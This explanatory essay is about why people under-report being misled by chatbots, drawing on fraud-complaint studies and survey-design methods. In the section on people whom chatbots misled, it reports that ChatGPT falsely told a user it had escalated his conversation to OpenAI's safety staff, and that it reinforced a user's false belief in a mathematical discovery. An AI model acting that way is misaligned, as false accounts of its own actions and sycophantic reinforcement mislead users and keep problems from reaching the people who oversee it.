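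Sharma, Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a better interface would help people give feedback. Twenty people each did one writing task with ChatGPT and one with a modified version that let them highlight passages, use ready-made instructions and get help wording their criticism. They gave more and better feedback with the modified version, as would be expected if people hold back because giving feedback takes effort. But the tasks were job and grant pitches about the participants' own experiences, so nobody had a false belief to be ashamed of.

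### Accounts from people whom chatbots misled

In the best-known case, shame did not stop the user from reporting what happened. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, spent part of May 2025 believing ChatGPT's claim that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break encryption. Google's Gemini eventually told him this was impossible. In NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), he recalls "the shame I felt, the embarrassment I felt." Yet he confronted ChatGPT, complained to its developer and told his story to *The New York Times*.

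ChatGPT told Brooks that it had passed the conversation to OpenAI's safety staff for review. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the chats in full, according to Fortune (2025), found that this was false. Futurism reports that ChatGPT cannot trigger a human review, and that Brooks got no useful help from his repeated messages to OpenAI's human support team. A less persistent user would probably have believed ChatGPT and stopped there. That user would be missing from the complaint data because of this second deception, and reassurance about shame would not fix that.

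James, a man from New York State who also spoke to NPR, thought ChatGPT was alive and spent $900 on a computer to free it. He hid the project from OpenAI "because if they found out, they could shut it down". He kept quiet out of attachment, but he did not yet know that the chatbot had misled him, so his case lowered r, the recognition rate. He realised it when he read an article about Brooks, which he then sent to his friends. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes another user who came to believe that the chatbot was being "tormented". A user who sees the chatbot as a victim is unlikely to complain about it.

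A television item about Brooks also helped Chad Nicholls, who spent six months developing a therapy chatbot after ChatGPT told him he had found a new way to train AI. He says in CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* that the item made him recognise his own experience. Both he and James joined the Human Line Project, a support group Brooks helped found. Publicity could have helped them both by showing them that the chatbot had misled them and by showing them that this happens to other people. A rise in complaints after a news story therefore doesn't show that the story relieved shame.

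For *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through similar episodes. Looking back, participants used phrases such as "Stupid" and "I was just wrong". One was unwilling to give up chatbots because they were too useful for work. Some had announced their AI-assisted discoveries or applied for patents, which gave them an audience to be embarrassed in front of.

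The Human Line Project also collected written accounts through a web form. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 95 accounts from users and 90 from relatives, friends and others. The share of accounts that mentioned a loss of insight, meaning that the user could not recognise the belief as false, was 37.9 percentage points higher among those written by other people than among users' own. Shame could produce such a gap if users left out humiliating details. Morrin and colleagues instead suggest that people with less insight are less able to recognise or report what happened, or that relatives write in about more severe cases. Of the 95 users, 52 disclosed a psychiatric diagnosis, so many were willing to share something that can carry a stigma.

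None of these people says that shame kept them from reporting to a developer. But they all agreed to tell a reporter, a researcher or a support group what had happened, and anyone too ashamed to do that would not appear in the accounts. Some users also take their complaints elsewhere. FedScoop's *Responsive Complaints* (2025) includes one, apparently sent to the Federal Trade Commission, that accuses OpenAI of "Deceptive and Unfair Practices" and asks the agency to hold it accountable. People who blame someone else, as this writer blames the company, have less to be ashamed of.

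### Why shame may matter more in AI feedback

A private button doesn't reduce self-blame, and it may not remove all the embarrassment. Sengupta and colleagues cite research in which people felt embarrassed even when buying condoms from a bathroom vending machine. A user who knows that the developer stores the whole conversation has more reason to imagine someone reading it than those buyers had to imagine someone watching them.

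Being fooled by a chatbot might also feel worse than being fooled by a person. A fraud victim can blame a skilled criminal, but a chatbot user can't, and may have ignored a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes. But Brooks told reporters that he felt betrayed by the technology, and someone who feels betrayed may be more eager to complain. Whether shame or betrayal is more common is an open question.

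There is better evidence that people feel ashamed of using AI at all. For *Stuck in a Spiral*, Hamilton, Nnam and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 US computing students between July and November 2025. Most hid their AI use from classmates or teachers, for example by closing tabs, dimming their screens or switching windows when a professor walked past. Some also felt bad in private, even when the course allowed AI. One student who had asked only for an example problem said, "I'm always talking down on myself". The interviewers did not ask directly about emotions, so students raised these feelings themselves, but the researchers read the transcripts looking for signs of shame and guilt.

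*If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), an interview study of workplaces, found that workers too hid their AI use to avoid negative judgements. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) points out that freelancers have a particular reason to hide it, since their next job depends on clients' reviews.

Their fears have some basis. In an experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers judged other workers who had done a task with AI recommendations available. On average, the penalty for adopting three more recommendations was slightly larger than the penalty for one wrong answer. When workers chose what to signal about themselves in AI-assisted work, they cared more about showing confidence in their own judgement than about showing effort or skill. Reporting that an AI misled you suggests that you trusted it over your own judgement, the impression these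 workers wanted to avoid.

This stigma should matter most when the person reading the report did not already know about the AI use. A student who clicks thumbs-down from a personal account reveals nothing new to the developer, but an accountant who reports a false answer to the firm's IT department reveals that they relied on the assistant and failed to check it. Embarrassment should therefore suppress more reports about companies' internal assistants than about consumer chatbots, if the stigma affects reporting at all. It may not, because hiding AI use from a professor is different from hiding an AI's mistake from its maker.

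### An experiment that would measure the effect

No known study directly measures how much shame reduces feedback on AI systems. A developer could run one by finding a false but harmless answer that its model gave to thousands of users, and an obvious failure that affected as many, such as an answer that broke off halfway. It would tell everyone in both groups what had gone wrong and invite them to report it.

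Half of each group, chosen at random, would get a neutral invitation to report the problem. The other half would get one meant to relieve self-blame, which says that the developer was at fault and that many careful people had the same problem. The users who met an obvious failure are needed for comparison because a friendlier message might bring in more reports from anyone. Only the extra increase among misled users would count as an effect of shame.

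Suppose each of the four groups has 10,000 users and they send the following numbers of reports (invented).

| Problem | Neutral invitation | Invitation that relieves self-blame |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading answer | 600 | 900 |
| Answer that broke off | 600 | 700 |

The second invitation adds 300 reports of the misleading answer and 100 of the broken one, so relieving shame accounts for the difference of 200, with a margin of error of about 100. With only 1,000 users in each group, the effect would be 20 reports and the margin of error about 32, so chance could explain it.

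Those 200 additional reports are a one-third increase over the 600 that misled users sent after the neutral invitation, but they equal only about 2% of the 9,400 misled users who sent nothing. Shame can therefore distort the number of complaints considerably while explaining very little of the silence. Both percentages are minimums, because one reassuring sentence is unlikely to remove all of a person's shame.

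To measure embarrassment separately, the developer could also promise a random half of every group that it will remove their names from reports before anyone reads them. If this promise increases reports of misleading answers more than reports of broken ones, people were worried about what others would think. If only the reassurance about blame has this effect, they were judging themselves.

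## Working out which users are missing from the reports

Suppose a chatbot's Portuguese-speaking users send half as many complaints per conversation as its English-speaking users. The model may mislead them half as often, or it may mislead them just as often while they report only half as many of the errors. It could even mislead them more often. The complaint rate alone isn't enough to tell which is true. A developer that assumes fewer complaints mean fewer errors will fix the English answers first.

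To separate the two, someone has to count the people harmed without relying on complaints. Fraud researchers can sometimes do this, because an agency that takes a company to court may get that company's customer records.

### Victims and complainants in nine fraud cases

In *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, Raval (2018), an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), used records from nine such cases and treated every customer as a victim. The companies sold things like dietary supplements, fake computer security scans and business coaching. The cases ranged from about 1,800 victims to over 12 million.

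Raval then collected complaints about the same companies from Consumer Sentinel, a database that combines complaints to government agencies and to the Better Business Bureaus. Raval matched each person's zip code to census figures on its residents, then calculated victims per head and complaints per head for each of 28,604 zip codes. Dividing complaints per head by victims per head gives complaints per victim, which measures how readily victims in an area complain, regardless of how many there are.

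One of the companies, Ideal Financial, bought the details of people who had applied for payday loans and charged them for nothing. In zip codes where most residents are Black, victims per head were 162% above the national average, but complaints per head were only 82% above it. There were therefore about 31% fewer complaints per victim than average (1.82 / 2.62 = 0.69). Complaints alone would have identified these areas as badly hit, but would have understated how badly.

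Areas also differ in income, education, age and other factors that might affect how often people complain, so Raval built a statistical model to hold these constant. Across all nine cases, complaints per victim were 61% lower in an all-Black area than in one with no Black residents, and 43% lower in an all-Hispanic area than in one with no Hispanic residents. Consumer Action's *New report* (2018) gives smaller gaps of 44% and 36%, apparently from an earlier draft of the paper. When each case was analysed separately, the estimated gap for Black areas was at least 49% in eight of the nine, though it was statistically significant in only six.

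These are differences between areas, so they can't show that Black victims complain less than their white neighbours. The Supplemental Fraud Survey, which interviewed individuals, found a difference in the same direction. According to the counts in Langton and colleagues, about 9% of Black victims told the police, compared with 15% of white victims, but the 9% is based on ten or fewer respondents who told the police.

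### Why victims in some areas complain less

The gap in complaints could arise because victims don't notice the fraud or don't know where to complain. If so, it should shrink when people lose thousands of dollars, since they would almost certainly notice and have good reason to find out where to complain. Raval therefore compared three cases with average losses above $2,000 with five in which people lost $30 to $110. The gap was larger in the high-loss cases for Black areas (80%, against 52%) but smaller for Hispanic areas (47%, against 76%). Lack of information may therefore explain part of the silence in Hispanic areas, but a large gap remained there.

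Distrust of government didn't explain the gaps well either. The Better Business Bureaus are private, yet complaints to them showed similar gaps. In the General Social Survey of US adults, Black and Hispanic respondents were at least as likely as white ones to trust government officials, but much less likely to trust people in general. 16% of Black and 17% of Hispanic respondents said that most people can be trusted, compared with 39% of white respondents.

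Raval concludes that low social trust is the more likely cause, but infers this from national surveys, with no measure of trust for the victims themselves. A complaint to an agency mostly helps other people, and someone who feels shut out of society may see little reason to file one. Clicking a thumbs-down also mostly helps others, so users who don't expect a company to care what they think may not bother.

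Shame could play a part too. Raval suggests that people who expect to be cheated may see the fraud as their own fault for being too trusting, but nothing in the nine cases measures self-blame.

### How a group can complain more and still be under-represented

*Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?* (Raval, 2019) covers 7.1 million complaints on all subjects made between 2014 and 2018. With other characteristics held constant, all-Black areas sent 43% more complaints per head than areas with no Black residents, which seems at first to contradict the earlier paper.

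Both findings can be true, because more complaints can come from an area with many more victims even though each victim is less likely to complain. This is easiest to see in fraud complaints, because the 43% also reflects a large number of complaints about banks, debt collectors and credit bureaus.

| Area, compared with one where the group's share is zero | Fraud complaints per head | Estimated fraud victims per head |
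|---|---|---|
| All residents Black | 7% higher | 161% higher |
| All residents Hispanic | 47% lower | 6% higher |
| All residents college-educated | 45% higher | 3% lower |

Dividing 1.07 by 2.61 gives 0.41, or 59% fewer complaints per victim in all-Black areas, close to the 61% from the nine cases. This isn't independent confirmation, because Raval estimated the number of victims by giving more weight to complaints from areas whose residents had complained less in the nine cases. The typical majority-Black zip code got about twice the weight of the typical zip code overall. The right-hand column is therefore correct only if victims of other frauds behave like the victims in those cases.

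Surveys suggest a smaller difference. According to the FTC's *Serving Communities of Color* (2021), a 2017 survey estimated that 19.2% of Black adults, 17.3% of Hispanic adults and 14.9% of non-Hispanic white adults had been victims of fraud. The rate for Black adults is about 29% higher than for white adults, and chance could explain the difference. The survey estimate needn't match Raval's, because surveys miss some victims and compare people, while Raval compares areas. In *Who is Victimized by Fraud?*, a study of customer records from 23 cases, Raval found more victims in heavily Black areas but fewer in heavily Hispanic ones. The low number of complaints from Hispanic areas may therefore partly reflect less fraud.

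The gap also depends on where people complain. All-Black areas sent only 14% more complaints per head to the FTC than areas with no Black residents, but 273% more to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a newer agency that deals with financial services. Subject matter doesn't fully explain the difference between the agencies, which remained large when Raval looked only at complaints about finance. A chatbot developer should likewise check separately who uses its thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, report forms and support messages, because a group that rarely uses one may be well represented in another.

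### Education and the type of fraud

*To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) analysed three FTC surveys, from 2005, 2011 and 2017. About 45% of victims had complained to someone other than family and friends, most often the seller or manufacturer, but only 4.8% had complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau. People with more education were more likely to complain.

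Anderson found no significant difference in complaint rates between racial and ethnic groups, although Hispanic victims complained somewhat less. This may not conflict with Raval's results, because most of the complaints in the surveys went to sellers and banks and would never have appeared in Raval's data. People who are willing to complain to a seller may still not write to an agency.

Complaint rates varied widely by type of fraud. Of people billed for something they had never agreed to buy, 61% complained to someone. About 20% of debt-relief victims complained to an agency or a Better Business Bureau, compared with under 1% of people who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product. A likely reason, given in Raval's later paper, is that buyers of some goods can't judge the quality even after using them, as with the pain-relief scams in AARP's 2022 survey.

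Much of the advice people get from chatbots is just as hard to judge, so complaints about subjects such as children's sleep or disputes with a landlord are likely to be missing, whoever the user is.

### Age

Age may make fraud victims less likely to admit they were defrauded, but more likely to report a fraud they have admitted. For a study published in 2011, AARP interviewed 723 fraud victims by telephone. Their names came from law-enforcement lists, so the researchers knew all of them had been defrauded. According to Senior Housing News' *Senior Fraud Cases are Underreported, Says New AARP Study*, 37% of those over 55 admitted it, compared with 56% of younger victims.

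The Supplemental Fraud Survey, however, found that older victims were more likely to go to the police. About 8% of victims aged 18 to 34 did so, compared with 11% of those aged 35 to 49, 19% of those aged 50 to 64 and 20% of those aged 65 or over.

The police figures cover only people who had told an interviewer about the loss, so they leave out older victims who would have denied it. In the complaint formula, being older may lower r × a (the share of victims who realise what happened and will say so) and raise s (the share of those who go on to report it).

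If both sets of figures applied to the same people, 37% of older victims would acknowledge the fraud and 20% of those would tell the police, so the police would hear from 7.4% of all older victims. They would hear from only 4.5% of younger victims (56% × 8%). An analyst who saw only the police reports would think older people were more open about fraud, even though nearly two-thirds of older victims had denied it.

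That calculation joins two very different studies, and AARP's own results don't support it. In its sample, only 25% of victims over 55 had reported the fraud to an authority, compared with 44% of younger victims. The reversal could also come from the mix of frauds. In the Supplemental Fraud Survey, 37% of victims of romance and similar frauds told the police, compared with only 10% of people cheated over products and services. If younger people mostly lose money on bad purchases, they will report less than older people who are equally open. Anderson found no significant link between age and complaining. Developers should measure each stage among their own users rather than take a correction for age from any of these studies.

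### Who gives feedback to chatbots

Cooper and Zafiroglu's 2023 survey partly describes the people who rate ChatGPT. About 84% of respondents had given some form of feedback. More than three-quarters were aged 18 to 34, and 63% were men. English was an everyday language for 61%, Portuguese for 13% and Polish for 12%. They were also unusually familiar with the technology. 41% had done more than experiment with AI or data science tools before ChatGPT, and 21% worked or had worked in the field.

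These figures partly reflect how the researchers recruited participants. They advertised on forums for programmers and AI enthusiasts, and invited only fluent English speakers from a paid survey site. They warn that their sample doesn't represent ChatGPT users or even those who give feedback.

Comparisons within the sample are more useful. Daily users were more likely than others to have clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, and people who had used AI tools before were more likely to have written a comment. Younger people and those who followed AI news felt more confident about judging the system. Commenting also varied by region, but otherwise the kinds of feedback people gave differed little between demographic groups. All these links were weak or moderate. The survey covered training in AI, which 27% of respondents had. That isn't the same as general education, so the survey doesn't show whether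 Anderson's finding about educated victims holds for chatbots.

People's reasons for commenting may matter more than their age or sex in determining who is missing. Commenters most often gave contributing to AI development as their main reason, followed by giving feedback on a particular use and reporting a bug. Concern about social or ethical problems was the least common of the listed reasons. Someone who asked about a rash and got a false answer may have no interest in improving AI, and may not think of the answer as a bug.

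The users most likely to be missing are beginners and people who use a chatbot only now and then. In the survey, 23% of respondents reported a barrier to using ChatGPT or giving feedback. The most common barriers were language and internet connections, even though most of the sample spoke English every day. These barriers are probably more common among users the survey couldn't reach.

Some people can't appear in the ratings. A user who discovers a false answer and stops using the chatbot doesn't leave a thumbs-down. A patient can't complain about a false answer that misled a nurse unless the patient learns where the advice came from.

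Different groups may also use the same rating buttons differently. Iowa State University's *Moving beyond Perceptions* describes research in which people from under-represented ethnic and racial groups tended to rate poor customer service less negatively than white people did. If chatbot users do the same, a high share of positive ratings in one group may come from gentler rating rather than better answers.

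### Comparing raters with all users

Unlike fraud researchers, a developer already holds the conversations of people who never complained. It can therefore follow Raval's method without waiting for a court case, if its privacy rules allow staff to read a sample.

1. Sort all conversations into groups using facts recorded for every one of them, such as the language, the country, the subject and how long the person has used the product. Classify rated and unrated conversations in the same way.

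2. Divide the number of ratings in each group by the number of conversations. This shows who is missing from the ratings, but not whether they had anything to complain about.

3. Draw a random sample from each group, ignoring ratings, and have people check the answers. The share of misleading answers in the sample does the job of Raval's customer records.

4. Divide the group's complaints about false answers by its estimated number of misleading answers. Leave out complaints about speed, tone or refusals.

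The numbers below are invented.

| | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 8,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Share with a misleading answer | 1% | 2% |
| Misleading answers | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Complaints about false answers | 320 | 60 |
| Complaints per million conversations | 40 | 30 |
| Complaints per 1,000 misleading answers | 4 | 1.5 |

The Portuguese answers look better when judged by complaints per conversation, though the model misleads Portuguese speakers twice as often. If checking conversations every month costs too much, the developer can weight later complaints instead. Here each Portuguese complaint would count 2.7 times as much as an English one (4 divided by 1.5). The weights need occasional checking because the mix of people who rate can change, as it may have in Claude's thumbs data.

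The samples don't have to be huge. Checking 5,000 conversations in each language would turn up about 50 misleading answers in English and 100 in Portuguese, with margins of error of roughly 14 and 20, enough to tell the two rates apart. Having too few complaints is often the bigger constraint. Raval left out any company with fewer than 150 complaints, and a developer that splits its users by language, country and subject at once will soon have groups with two or three each.

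Weighting also assumes that the people who complain resemble the silent members of their group. If the 60 Portuguese complaints all came from software engineers, counting each one 2.7 times would give more weight to the engineers' problems and still miss those of a pensioner asking about medicines. A group that sends no complaints stays at zero whatever its weight. The people checking answers also share some of the users' difficulty, because nobody can look up whether a colleague really dislikes someone.

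The larger obstacle is that a developer may not know its users' age, education or ethnicity. Raval used addresses instead, and a developer could do the same for subscribers who give a billing address. That would leave out free users, who may differ most from the typical rater. It would also describe neighbourhoods rather than individuals, so a 20-year-old student in a retirement town would count as evidence about older people. Guessing these characteristics from how someone writes would be intrusive and often wrong.

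A voluntary survey would be more direct. The developer could ask a random sample of users for their age group and education, then look up whether they had rated anything rather than rely on their memory. It would have to match survey answers to ratings before removing identities from the ratings, or store a broad label such as "aged 50 to 64" with each rating. But people who ignore feedback buttons probably ignore surveys too. The developer can check for this by comparing those who answered with those who didn't on what it already knows about both groups, such as how often they use the chatbot and what they ask about. If occasional users rarely answer, the survey is missing the same people as the ratings.

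## Asking users about being misled so that they answer truthfully

Users who ignore the thumbs buttons may still answer a survey, though not always truthfully. Someone who missed a deadline because a chatbot got the date wrong may answer "no" when asked if a chatbot has deceived them, either to avoid feeling foolish or because "deceived" seems too strong a word. Survey designers can reduce both problems with methods that range from simple changes in wording to elaborate designs that keep each person's answer secret even from the researcher.

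### Asking about events instead of labels

To answer yes to "Did the assistant deceive you?", users have to judge that an answer was false, that they believed it and that this amounts to deception. "Have you found out that something the assistant told you was wrong?" only requires them to report whether something happened.

Fraud researchers have measured how much the wording of a question matters. *The Scope of the Problem* (Deevy and Beals, 2013) describes a survey of 2,364 US adults by the FINRA Foundation, an investor-education body. Asked directly whether they had ever been victims of financial fraud, 4% said yes. When the researchers asked instead about 11 kinds of offer that are often fraudulent, such as penny stocks and lottery prizes, 11% turned out to have lost money in a likely fraud. The extra seven points include people who knew they had been defrauded but wouldn't say so, people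 who didn't know, and probably some who had lost money on a genuine investment.

The questions a survey asks can greatly affect how many people report an experience. In an experiment with US college women, some participants answered the National Crime Victimization Survey's screening questions about rape and sexual assault, while others answered a wide range of questions describing specific acts. The three-month rape rate was 0.16% with the standard questions and 1.7% with the specific ones.

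Specific questions also help people remember. Someone who has had 400 conversations with a chatbot may not remember a false answer when asked about "errors", but may remember one when asked about medicines, travel or a dispute at work. Deevy and Beals describe another memory problem, called telescoping, in which people remember a vivid event as more recent than it was. Asking what has happened since a landmark such as New Year's Day gives people a clearer starting point than asking about "the past year".

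The wording can also make an embarrassing answer easier to give. When researchers began a question about voting by saying that many people had been sick, unregistered or short of time, fewer respondents claimed to have voted. Deevy and Beals suggest a similar opening for fraud surveys, which says that very intelligent people fall for lottery schemes. A chatbot developer could write, "Many careful people have relied on an answer that turned out to be wrong." This sentence may encourage people to report being misled when they weren't, so the developer should show it to a random half of respondents and compare the answers.

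### How wording and scope change the result

Langton and colleagues compared the Supplemental Fraud Survey's rate of 1.25% with the rates in 14 other sources, which ranged from below 0.1% to 21%.

| What the figure covers | Rate |
|---|---|
| Complaints to the Better Business Bureau's scam database | 0.01% |
| Fraud recorded by US police forces | 0.07% |
| Fraud in England and Wales, without identity theft | 1.5% |
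| Money lost to fraud, in an AARP survey | 2.1% |
| 17 types of consumer fraud, in a Federal Trade Commission survey | 10.8% |
| Investment fraud, among US investors | 18.3% |
| Technical-support scams, in 11 countries | 21.0% |

The lowest rates come from complaint and police records, which contain only what people reported. But the rates from surveys alone range from 1.5% to 21%. The two highest rates each cover a single type of fraud, even though a survey of one type should find fewer victims than a survey of many. One reason is that the surveys covered different groups of people. An investor has more chances to lose money to investment fraud than an adult with no savings.

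The definition of an incident matters just as much. In the AARP survey, 2.1% of people had lost money, 6.8% had responded to a fraudulent offer and 67% had received one. If a chatbot developer doesn't distinguish between receiving a false answer, believing it and acting on it, its headline figure could rise or fall thirtyfold with no change in the model.

Neutral wording doesn't guarantee a good estimate. In *Findings from a Pilot Study to Measure Financial Fraud*, DeLiema, Mottola and Deevy (2017) tested an early version of the Supplemental Fraud Survey on an online panel of 2,000 US adults. They left out the words "fraud", "scam" and "victim", and asked about negative financial experiences in which someone had misrepresented or hidden something to get money. Half of the panel reported such an experience in the past year, about 40 times the rate in the national survey that followed. Only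 52% of them thought that whoever took their money had cheated them on purpose.

Wording can't explain the whole difference, because the pilot panel was not a random sample and the later survey used interviewers as well as narrower questions. But many of the pilot's "victims" may just have made a bad purchase. A broad question about chatbots would likewise collect complaints about slow replies and dull prose. When RTI tested the national survey online, it asked for a short description after every "yes", which showed which questions were picking up the wrong incidents. A developer can do the same and have someone read the descriptions.

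False positives distort survey results especially badly when the event is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 users have discovered a false answer, and 2% of all respondents choose the wrong option by mistake, because they misread the question or click the wrong button. The survey misses 2 of the 100 but wrongly counts 198 of the other 9,900, giving a total of 296, almost three times the true number.

### Framing the survey

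Respondents also take cues from a survey's title and opening questions. *The Impact of Survey Context on Self-Reported Rates of Fraud Victimization* (Beals, 2014) measured this effect in an experiment connected with the FINRA Foundation. Beals randomly assigned 3,000 US adults aged 25 to 95 from an online panel to one of three versions of a survey.

The crime version was titled "Crime and Fraud in the United States". Its stated purpose was to help control crime, and it began with six questions about events such as robbery, assault and break-ins. The consumer version was about "Consumer Buying Behavior and Fraud" and began with six questions about experiences such as buying from a telemarketer. The neutral version was called "Fraud in the United States" and had no such opening questions.

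Everyone then read the same definition of fraud and answered the same questions about 20 types of fraud and any other fraud. All three versions used the label "fraud" or a form of it, with questions such as whether someone selling an investment had "defrauded" the respondent. The experiment therefore tested the effect of the context around the questions, not the effect of describing events instead of labelling them as fraud.

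In the neutral version, 28% of people reported fraud in the past year, compared with 27% in the consumer version and 24% in the crime version. The effect differed sharply between groups.

| Respondents | Neutral version | Crime version |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 28% | 24% |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 42% | 29% |
| Aged 35 to 64 | 26% | 26% |
| Aged 65 and over | 22% | 12% |
| Rated their own social status highly | 39% | 23% |
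| Rated it medium or low | 25% | 23% |
| Black | 26% | 33% |
| All other races | 28% | 21% |

The group figures come from a statistical model that accounts for age, race and self-rated status. People counted as having high status if they placed themselves on one of the top three rungs of a ten-rung ladder.

Beals suggests that questions about burglary and assault led people to count only the most serious frauds, but this doesn't fit all the results. Most people would consider investment fraud serious, yet reports of it fell from 14% to 8%, while reports of consumer fraud fell less, from 24% to 20%. Embarrassment might explain the results for people with high self-rated status, who may dislike seeing themselves as crime victims, but the experiment didn't test that. Beals says the mechanism remains unknown.

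The reversal among Black respondents is also hard to interpret. Only 278 of them saw the neutral or crime version, so the rise from 26% to 33% has a margin of error of about 11 points and could be due to chance. But the difference between their reaction and everyone else's is statistically significant.

The experiment does not show which version is more accurate, either. The neutral version produced more reports of fraud, but some of the extra reports may have been bad purchases that the crime version correctly discouraged people from reporting. The sample was also not random.

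Framing matters most when a developer compares groups. Black respondents reported slightly less fraud than others in the neutral version, but 12 points more in the crime version. An analyst with only one version would have drawn the wrong conclusion about either race or framing, with no way to tell which. A chatbot developer that wants to know whether older users are misled more often should try at least two framings, such as "AI harms" and "How accurate were your answers?", and check whether the gap between age groups appears with each.

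The effect is modest for the population as a whole. A fall from 28% to 24% cuts the number of reported victims by a seventh. The Supplemental Fraud Survey was part of a crime survey, but this effect is too small to explain why it found so few victims.

### Removing the interviewer

People are more likely to give answers that make them look good when someone is listening. Chang and Krosnick (2010) randomly assigned participants in a laboratory to answer questions on a computer or over an intercom with an interviewer. Those at the computer showed less social desirability bias.

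An Australian study, *Comparison of Self-Reported Telephone Interviewing and Web-Based Survey Responses*, asked the same young people the same questions by telephone and online. Their answers differed significantly on 14 of 42 questions, and they generally disclosed more online. The differences were more common on questions that respondents rated as highly sensitive, such as those about cyberbullying and suicidal thoughts.

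The benefit varies even among embarrassing subjects. *Precision and Disclosure in Text and Voice Interviews on Smartphones* found that people disclosed more by text than by voice, and more to automated systems than to human interviewers. But text increased disclosure about smoking, exercise and sexual partners, while automation increased it about drinking and religious attendance. No one has shown which of these patterns would hold when people are asked whether they believed a chatbot.

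Getting people to disclose more doesn't always make their answers more accurate, so the best evidence comes from studies that can check the answers. *More is not always better* describes a study in which Kreuter and colleagues asked university alumni about poor academic results and compared their answers with the university's records. Some alumni spoke to a telephone interviewer, some used an automated telephone system and others answered online. The paper uses the study to illustrate why removing the interviewer is among the most promising ways to get honest answers.

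The Supplemental Fraud Survey seems to contradict this, because it found no significant difference in reported fraud between people interviewed in person (1.17%) and those interviewed by telephone (1.31%). But both groups spoke to an interviewer. The result suggests that people find it no easier to confide in an interviewer by telephone than in person, but it doesn't show what would have happened if they had answered alone. Langton and colleagues also found no pattern by method across nine other fraud surveys, although those surveys differed in so many ways that a moderate effect would have been hard to see.

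Chatbot developers already survey most users online, usually without an interviewer. But a user who answers while logged in may still suspect, perhaps correctly, that the company will attach the answer to their account. *Unraveling honest responding*, a review of ways to reduce social desirability bias, describes studies that vary this by having participants agree to answer anonymously, confidentially, or confidentially with a link to official records. A developer that matches survey answers to conversations is asking users to accept the third arrangement. Matching lets the developer check what the chatbot said, but may discourage the people it most wants to hear from. To test this, the developer could match the answers of a random half of respondents, tell them so, and leave the other half anonymous. If more of the anonymous half report that the chatbot gave them a false answer, matching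 is probably discouraging such reports.

### Using a chatbot as the interviewer

A chatbot can ask follow-up questions that a form can't, at little cost. In *Can AI interview?* (2026), Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues randomly assigned 41 university students to a text interview with a person or with a small language model. The interviews were about seeking help with academic work, including a time when the student needed help and didn't ask for it. The AI asked more than twice as many questions and got about 65% more text from the students. The researchers found no difference in how specific the answers were, though the study was too small to rule out a sizeable one.

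Only students in the AI group skipped questions. They may have felt less pressure to answer a machine, which would help a researcher who prefers no answer to a polite but false one. But a chatbot whose questions users feel free to skip will also miss some of the accounts it was meant to collect. Guven and colleagues didn't measure whether students were more honest with the AI, and every student knew whether a person or an AI was asking.

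When researchers ask people directly, most don't expect to confide more in a machine. In *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025), 14 participants said some things were easier to tell a chatbot, 6 preferred a person and 44 saw no great difference. Those who preferred the chatbot mentioned subjects such as embarrassing medical questions and said it didn't judge them. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), 5 of 15 people felt more comfortable or more willing to share with an AI interviewer, but some gave shallower answers because they had no listener to satisfy.

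A friendlier chatbot may bring back some of users' reluctance to answer truthfully. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a position paper mostly by staff of the research company VKL, cites a study in which more conversational chatbots led people to disclose more about themselves but also slightly increased social desirability bias. If users treat the chatbot as company, they may try to impress it.

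Follow-up questions can also change what people think. Researchers randomly divided 2,243 US adults between AI interviews and ordinary survey questions about immigration and tariffs. According to Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions*, the AI interviewer got more information from people but may have influenced their views. In a survey about false answers, a chatbot that asks "Did anything about that reply seem off to you later?" could cause doubts that users then report.

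Interviewing users this way also puts their privacy at risk. *Disclose with Care* (2026) reports an experiment in which 188 people discussed a sensitive topic with a chatbot, and confirms that people tend to overshare. Letting participants revise the transcript with AI help reduced the personal details they disclosed without making the data worse. Any developer that runs such interviews should offer a similar option.

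None of these studies had a chatbot ask about its own mistakes. Users might be reluctant to criticise the assistant directly, or they might welcome the chance. Until someone tests this, a plain form with an optional comment box is the safer way to count misled users, and a chatbot is better suited to asking for details from users who have already said they were misled.

### Randomised response

Some people won't trust a promise of anonymity. Randomised response, a method Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, protects them even if the researcher breaks that promise. Each respondent uses a spinner that nobody else can see. With probability p it points to the statement "I have relied on a chatbot's answer that I later learned was false", and otherwise it points to "I have never done so". The respondent says only whether the chosen statement is true of them, so a "yes" could come from someone who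 has relied on a false answer or from someone who hasn't.

The researcher can still work out the total. Let π be the true share of people who have had the experience and λ the share who say yes. People with the experience say yes when the spinner picks the first statement, and everyone else says yes when it picks the second, so

λ = pπ + (1−p)(1−π)

Rearranging gives

π = (λ − (1−p)) / (2p − 1)

If p is 0.7 and 38% of respondents say yes, then π = (0.38 − 0.30) / 0.40 = 0.20, so 20% of all respondents have relied on an answer they later learned was false.

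The randomness that protects people also makes the estimate less precise. With these numbers, randomised response needs about nine times as many respondents as a direct question for the same margin of error. If 1,000 people respond and the estimate is 20%, the margin of error is plus or minus 2.5 points for a direct question and 7.5 points for randomised response.

With p at 0.9, the survey needs only about twice as many respondents as direct questioning would, but it protects them less. A person who says yes has a 69% chance of having had the experience, compared with 37% when p is 0.7, and a nervous respondent may notice that a "yes" reveals more.

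The method works only if people follow the instructions. Suppose 10% of respondents distrust the procedure and say no whatever the spinner shows. The share of yes answers falls from 38% to 34.2%, and the estimate falls from 20% to 10.5%. People who click at random raise the estimate when the experience is rare. If the true share is 1% and 10% of respondents answer at random, the estimate is about 6%.

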